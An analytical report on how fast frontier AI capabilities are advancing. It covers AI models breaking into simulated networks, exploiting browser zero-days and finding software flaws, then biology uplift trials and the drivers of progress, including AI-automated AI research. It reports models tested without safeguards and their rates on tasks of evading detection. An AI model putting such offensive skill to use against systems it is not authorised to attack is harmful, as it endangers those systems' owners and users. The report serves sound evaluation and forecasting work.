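An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

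These results are much less likely to be due to chance than the earlier ones. If the model's true success rate were under about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm had the models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but cheap added software then closed the gap between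 it and the other models.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," but a model completed it the first time AISI used it. Comparing the five-hour run with the five months of construction, as some coverage did, does not show how the model compares with human attackers, because building a test and passing it are different tasks and AISI did not time humans on Zero Energy. The construction time matters more for future measurement, because at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the best models' time horizon more than doubles while AISI builds one such range.

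### How far Zero Energy resembles a real attack

AISI tested the models without the safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, that OpenAI applies to its public versions, and its copy of GPT-6.2 Astra was a pre-release version. The results therefore show what the models can do for someone who gets past the safeguards or has permission to work without them.

Zero Energy also had no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond, only automated protection on its computers. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to notice an intruder, though a five-hour run overnight might not.

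Skill at avoiding detection also seems to have improved less than other skills. In tests that the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. This is a reason to doubt that Astra would do as well against a watchful organisation, although nobody has tested that on Zero Energy.

The most awkward caveat is that an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, when AISI had meant them to break in from outside. They still had no login credentials. AISI now treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold, so Zero Energy is more like The Last Ones than AISI intended. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

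The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and old systems found in a typical company's network. AISI switched off some of the protections built into Windows because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both choices made the attack easier. The small, simple network could have made it harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search.

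The models also had no internet access or human help, which held them back. AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Despite these limits, the range supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for hacking. AISI considers that the models met one of the two conditions for that level by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target. But the test did not involve staying hidden, keeping access or doing damage, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

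### Flaws in real software

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from general release but, through Project Glasswing, gave large technology companies and other organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

One of the flaws was 27 years old and could crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the developers had fixed that flaw, but 99% of the others were still unfixed at the time, and Anthropic had not yet said how many it had validated. The model's skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks.

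Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious new flaws in public records for 21 notable organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

The surge does not prove that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, so organisations began searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

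The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest the same. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found only one flaw, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

A strong model can find weaknesses in a real system cheaply. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' data. The route took five steps and a routine review would probably have missed it, but finding it cost less than £150 in tokens.

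### Can small models find the same flaws?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concludes that the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model.

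If that is right, restricting access to Mythos Preview did little to limit who could find flaws, and the sudden advance of April 2026 was smaller than it looked.

Critics replied that AISLE had set an easier problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the small models had detailed help, including instructions on which parts of the code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs.

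A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the small models recognised the flaw in all 18 checks on flawed code but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 checks on harmless code. If one passage in a thousand contained a real flaw, a scan of a thousand passages at those rates would flag it along with about 666 harmless ones, and someone would have to check them all.

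Fort answers that numbers can make up for skill, because many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to choose where to look. This is plausible if the findings are easy to check. A working exploit is one of the surest checks because it proves that the flaw is real, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in building exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that even the sceptical reports allow for such a lead, although they expect it to shrink.

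Epoch AI reached a similar view after reviewing the public evidence. Models before Mythos Preview were already very good at finding flaws. The new model raised fewer false alarms, was better at judging how serious a flaw was, and was much better at turning one into an attack. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to build complete attacks concerned them most. AISLE's objection is therefore fairly strong for finding flaws but much weaker for exploiting them.

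### ExploitBench and FrontierCyber

ExploitBench measures only the ability to exploit flaws, using 41 real ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and is scored on a 16-step scale by how much control it gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

All 41 flaws were already public, so Astra's training data could have included descriptions of them, or working exploits. To check, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of Astra's advantage, though OpenAI ran the test itself and gave Astra the wider permissions it reserves for approved security users.

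Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on finding and exploiting flaws in current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Irregular gives the model a goal but doesn't plant a flaw for it to find. Some of the 226 challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw. Irregular sorted them by predicted difficulty and ran both models on the same set. The table also gives results from two other Irregular suites: CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, and a group of shorter tasks.

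| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |

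The difficulty labels are imperfect. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The total scores are therefore more informative than the breakdown by difficulty, except at the highest level, where neither model solved anything. Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

Astra exploited a browser zero-day in Irregular's test, but this was only part of a break-in because Irregular had turned off the barrier that normally contains such an attack. In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra also got through that kind of barrier.

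### Which results show a faster pace

The time horizons from AISI and Lyptus cover enough models on one scale to show acceleration. Lyptus's doubling time is much shorter measured from 2024 than from 2019, and AISI's estimates of the doubling time probably fell for a similar reason. METR's software tasks show a matching change. Together, these results are good evidence that AI hacking ability has grown faster since about 2024 than it did before.

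It is less clear whether the pace rose again in 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). But the index includes AISI's tasks and ranges, so it only partly confirms AISI's finding.

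A model can also score above the trend without progress having sped up for good. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview, scored only modestly higher on hacking benchmarks. That fits a single jump followed by ordinary progress about as well as it fits a lasting increase in the pace of progress.

More recent scores come from CyScenarioBench, on which Mythos Preview scored 29% in April 2026, Mythos 5 scored 37% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in September. In log-odds, the scale on which METR's curve is a straight line, the best score rose about twice as fast from June to September as from April to June. This hints at acceleration, but it is based on only three models and ten scenarios.

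According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. The revisions would show that progress had sped up if the earlier forecasts extrapolated the existing trend, but if those forecasts were cautious guesses, they may only have been too low.

The other results show that ability is higher, but not that it is rising faster. Zero Energy has no earlier series of scores for comparison, and AISI cannot say precisely how much harder it is than The Last Ones. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure how much further it could have gone. The number of flaws Mythos Preview found depends on how much Anthropic and its partners spent on the search.

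FrontierCyber shows a large gain between July and September, but the comparison covers only two models. Most of its challenges remain unsolved, so it could still be used to measure the pace of progress as Irregular tests more models.

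## The evidence from biology and chemistry

Checking laboratory instructions takes much longer than checking an exploit, because someone has to get materials and equipment, and sometimes wait weeks for cells to grow. If the experiment fails, the instructions may be wrong, or the person following them may have made a mistake. Most tests in biology and chemistry therefore measure models' knowledge, and few measure what people can do with a model's help.

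These fields also lack a common scale like METR's time horizon. Testers usually compare a model's score with that of human experts, which shows when models pass the experts but not how fast the models are improving. The public evidence is incomplete because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse and has published only some of its research on how people use models in the laboratory.

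### Knowledge and troubleshooting

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which presents practical laboratory problems in text and images. Ranking models against experts leaves almost no room to measure further progress, because even a far better model could outperform only the remaining 6% of experts.

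GPT-6 Astra also did better than most experts on OpenAI's own troubleshooting test in September 2026. But the two tests used different questions and experts, so their results cannot show how much models improved between o3 and Astra.

AISI has a longer record, covering models released from 2022 to October 2025. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. It also tests whether models can work out what went wrong in an experiment from a written description or a picture.

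| AISI test | Expert score | First model above the experts | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. The experts scored 44%, so a score almost 90% higher is about 83%. A perfect score would be 127% higher than the experts', so this test also leaves little room to measure further improvement.

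Because the experts scored low, the first model to outscore them at troubleshooting could still have been wrong more than half the time. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would get less help from such a model than the comparison with experts suggests.

The dates in the table come from different tests, so they cannot show acceleration. The biology questions allow a rough check, because AISI used them throughout. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the experts' 38%, or roughly 23%. They passed the experts in early 2024 and reached about 61% in 2025. In log-odds, the first gain was about 0.7 and the second about 0.9. Depending on which months the first and last scores come from, the annual pace could have fallen slightly or more than doubled.

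Progress on written biology questions may well have sped up when reasoning models appeared, as it did in mathematics and programming. But these three scores aren't enough to confirm it, and AISI's series ends before the 2026 models. AISI reports less about chemistry, where models had a later start but were improving quickly in 2025.

AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory instructions, which takes an expert several hours and a model a few seconds. Other models grade the instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024. AISI checked selected instructions in a laboratory, which makes the grades more credible, but most scores still depend on grading by models.

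Written tests of uplift have a similar limitation. AISI's comparison of non-experts with and without models, for example, measured the instructions they wrote, not what they could do in a laboratory. A large multiplier can also hide a low success rate. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* criticises a trial in which models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks about fourfold. It points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got most of the work wrong.

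### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

The strongest evidence on uplift comes from a trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

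The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no instruction in laboratory technique. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

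The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, compared with five without. In the table, P is the probability of an advantage at least this large for the group with models if the models made no difference. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No (P = 0.759) |
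| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | No (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Yes (P = 0.025) |

Cell culture means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. Participants with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner, a significant difference, and needed fewer attempts. None of the other individual tasks showed a significant difference in success.

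The significant result for regular attenders is fragile. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would double the P value to about 0.05, the conventional limit. Leaving out people who missed sessions also weakens the protection of random assignment, because the models might have affected who kept coming. And testing several tasks raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

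The lack of a significant result on the main measure is weak evidence too, because far fewer people succeeded than anyone had expected. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

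Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit, but they make a fivefold benefit from mid-2025 models very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

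Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The steps within a task build on each other, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead, which makes this count weaker evidence than it sounds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems right.

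A single trial measures uplift only once, so it can't show how fast uplift is changing. Repeating the trial often enough to find out would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial's eight weeks were over, and the results came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. At the recent pace, the time horizon for software tasks nearly doubles twice in that time.

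By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Showing that uplift had grown from one trial to the next would take even more people.

### Design models and laboratory agents

The concern extends beyond general-purpose chatbots to specialised biological design models, which are trained on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences and can propose new molecules. Using them has generally required some expertise. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, GPT-4 could give people step-by-step instructions for protein design tools in 2023, and agents can now do some of the design work themselves.

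This could increase risk by giving people who could not have used the specialised tools some of those tools' capabilities, and by letting experts test many more designs than before. The second effect is relevant to OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which covers experts developing new threats. Trials with novices cannot measure this effect.

AISI tested whether AI agents could design plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. By late 2025, agents given only general instructions could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they struggled to produce a complete and correct design. AISI still thinks that such help might cut the work from weeks to days. A partly finished design may be useful to a trained biologist, who can correct the mistakes.

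After a first design, researchers usually have to learn from each experiment and choose a better one. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this skill with CRISPR screens, in which scientists alter many genes to find which ones affect a cell. Models chose which genes to test next, with or without the results of earlier rounds. Models from several families chose better when they could see the results. One earlier study found that feedback made little difference to several AI agents, while another found that sufficiently capable models benefited substantially.

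*Biology-in-the-loop* also combined a general-purpose model, which made the early choices, with a specialised one that took over later. The combination learned more from the results than general-purpose models did alone. This supports GovAI's concern about agents that use specialised tools, because testing each kind of model alone would miss what they can do together.

Models are also starting to operate laboratory equipment. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and other instruments. People designed the experiments, worked at the bench and judged whether each step had succeeded. The model did part of the skilled work, but people who could recognize a good result were still involved throughout.

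None of this work measures how fast these capabilities are advancing. AISI's plasmid test comes closest, because AISI ran it on successive models, but it measures only the planning before an experiment. *Biology-in-the-loop* and *LabApprentice* show important abilities, but each used its own test at only one point in time.

### Does tacit skill still limit misuse?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and rarely write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If it is the main barrier to making a biological weapon, AI models that give better answers to written questions may add little danger.

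Much of what happened in Active Site's laboratory fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Their belief that the models were helping also fell between the second and eighth weeks.

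Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. The trial also made parts of the work easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

But the trial is also evidence against the tacit-skill argument. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. At least this skill was easier to pick up than experts had thought, and models seem to have helped people pick it up faster.

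Participants may also have got less from the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although by mid-2025 AISI was finding that models beat experts at troubleshooting from pictures. However, neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at cell culture, so underuse is probably not the whole explanation.

AISI's own laboratory studies conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the numbers behind these findings, and the link between use and success may not be causal, since determined people may both ask more questions and do better work. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to treat one trial as conclusive.

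The tacit-skill argument is much weaker for people who already have laboratory training. They have the hands-on skill that novices lack, and they are better able to catch a model's mistakes. There are fewer of them than novices, but each needs less help. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it cannot show how much models would help this group.

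It also cannot show how much newer models would help novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill are all changing. The most defensible reading is that a lack of tacit skill still held back most complete novices in mid-2025, even with good models. Whether it still does is unknown, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

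Forecasters see laboratory skill as only one of the barriers to causing an outbreak. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked them to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This implies that a large gain in skill would raise the risk substantially, but that other barriers, such as a lack of intent or of access to materials, would still hold most people back.

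### Warnings from British intelligence

On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, said the greatest concern about AI misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or even new pathogens. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) also reports that MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports McCallum's warning that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons.

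McCallum also said the feared outcome had not yet happened, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). His warning is therefore about what AI might make possible. His access to secret intelligence gives it some weight, but outsiders cannot check his reasoning, and he did not estimate how fast the risk is growing.

On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the UK's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, similarly warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two warnings in two months show that senior officials take the risk seriously, but they are not independent evidence of it, because both agencies serve the same government and probably share much of the same intelligence.

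MI5 now has a dedicated body for such assessments, the AI Threat Assessment Centre. McCallum announced its launch in the October speech, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). The centre draws on expertise from AISI and other agencies. If AISI has kept running its unpublished biology tests on new models, the centre may know more about the pace of progress than anyone relying on public results.

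## What drives the pace and what could slow it

Models have improved faster at programming and hacking since about 2024 than they did before. Whether the faster pace continues depends on its cause, because a better training method may speed up progress only once, while AI that helps build better AI could speed it up repeatedly.

### Training on tasks a machine can check

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to use what it has learned. Since late 2024, they have relied much more in this second stage on reinforcement learning with tasks that software can check. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that worked. People don't have to grade the attempts, so developers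 can do this on an enormous scale.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough idea of how much this contributed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. These appear to be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. At that pace, the 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

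Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That cannot explain all of it, because o3 also reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the benchmark data don't show how much each contributed. The three also depend on each other, since a model has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning well.

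Part of this speed-up may be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training, so companies could expand it much faster than they could buy chips. Raising its share of a fixed computing budget from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but one more doubling would use up the whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does.

### More computation per task and better tools

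A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches and check its own work. In Lyptus's hacking tests, a larger budget improved results by about as much as ten months of progress. But users pay for the extra tokens on every task, so progress that relied on ever larger budgets would eventually become too expensive.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains probably don't depend on unsustainable growth in the compute used to run models. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so AI doesn't become less competitive if its costs rise only in line with task length. In one case that supports Redwood's view, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy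 range at less than half the median cost of GPT-6 Astra.

Progress also comes from better tools, meaning the software around a model that runs its commands, stores its notes and can divide work among several copies. Cheap improvements to this software can raise the performance of many existing models at once, as in Booz Allen's hacking test. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the long-term trend comes from tools and how much from the models themselves.

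### More chips

Three Epoch AI analyses measure the supply of computing power: *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li). Our World in Data uses Epoch's records to track the computation used in training.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
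| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Computation used to train notable models | 4.3-fold | Since 2010 |

Chips alone cannot explain the acceleration. Growth in chip sales slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, just as capabilities began to improve faster. Even steady growth in supply would tend to produce steady exponential progress rather than an acceleration. More chips are still essential because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use a lot of computation.

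The capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year according to Li. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as before, largely because of newer chips. The speed of generating text depends on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it fetches the model's parameters from memory. Epoch expects this growth to slow.

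Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. That is about a fourfold rise in two months, nearly as much as the world's capacity to run agents grew in a year.

### Why hacking may improve faster than other skills

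Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can check whether an exploit gave the model control of its target, so developers don't need a security expert to judge each attempt. They can also make new training exercises from publicly known software flaws.

Hacking also builds on programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, write its own code and fix its mistakes. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve these skills, so their models can get better at hacking without any training aimed at it. Anthropic says this is how Mythos Preview became so capable at hacking.

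Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much either factor contributes to progress in hacking. The closest evidence is Epoch's finding that progress accelerated on measures dominated by programming and mathematics. But WeirdML V2, a test that tightly limits tools and attempts, showed no acceleration, even though its code can also be scored automatically. Automatic scoring may therefore not be enough to speed up progress if the training conditions differ from the test.

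This could mean slower progress on attacks where a mistake alerts the defenders and ends the attempt. GPT-6 Astra barely beat its predecessor at avoiding detection, despite large gains in finding and exploiting flaws.

### How AI research could feed back on itself

AI models that improve AI software could help build more capable models, which would then make further improvements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could speed up research. A company could run many copies of an AI researcher at once, day and night, for as long as it had the chips. Later versions might also have better ideas than human researchers.

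A simple equation shows when this would make progress accelerate:

growth rate of A = k · R · A^(−1/r)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. R is research effort and k is a constant. The last term makes further improvements harder to find as A rises, and a smaller r means that they get harder more quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate r:

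r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency quadruples each time research effort doubles, r is 2.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research those chips can do, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−1/r). If r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. With r at 2, for example, a fourfold improvement doubles the growth rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and with r at 0.5 the same improvement cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

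People still do much of the research, so a 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by φ%, where φ is less than 1. Feedback then makes growth speed up indefinitely only if φr is greater than 1. If φr is less than 1, and people and chips keep adding to research effort at a steady rate, progress settles at a constant pace, 1/(1 − φr) times what it would be without feedback. If φr is 0.5, for instance, progress becomes twice as fast and then stops accelerating.

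Past data can make r look too high. Davidson explains that some new algorithms help more in larger training runs. In one illustration, an algorithm multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Companies have been enlarging their runs, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from having more chips.

In another of Davidson's invented examples, efficiency rises 3.3-fold in a year as companies would usually measure it, but 2.5-fold with computation held fixed. Using the lower figure reduces r by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

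### What OpenAI's research data show

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how much AI research AI already does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a great deal over that period.

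OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

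The unfinished tasks limit how much time agents can save. If researchers gave agents every task, all tasks were equally long, and agents did their 46% instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%. The work would then go at most 1.9 times as fast. At March's success rate, the limit would have been 1.3 times. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain, but this calculation also leaves out the experiments agents can run that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

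Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary. METR's *Notes* page summarises an argument by Thomas Kwa, who starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Todd thinks, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Both could be right, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

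### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers calculate pretraining loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is another way to express the same measure. This model's perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

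In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding advances in AI. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than it had from 2022 until then.

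This is the opposite of what standard scaling laws predict. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls as a power law when developers use more computation. A common form is:

loss = E + B / C^α

C is the computation used, E is the floor that loss cannot fall below, however much computation is used, and B and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the floor, so each one lowers loss by less than the one before. If C grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore fall more slowly every year.

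For the decline to be seven times as fast, C, which counts better algorithms and data as extra computation, would have to grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If C had been doubling every year, for example, it would now have to grow at least 128-fold a year. New chips could not supply that much growth, so something else must have changed.

AI-assisted research is one possible explanation for the rapid fall in loss, but OpenAI may also have been catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, already scored about as well as GPT-5.5. So in the first months of the rapid fall, OpenAI was partly returning to a level it had reached a year earlier.

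gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, sets out the case for catching up. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, and solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use chips that it had been unable to use well before. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the timing well, and it implies that the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI had an unreleased model with a lower loss still.

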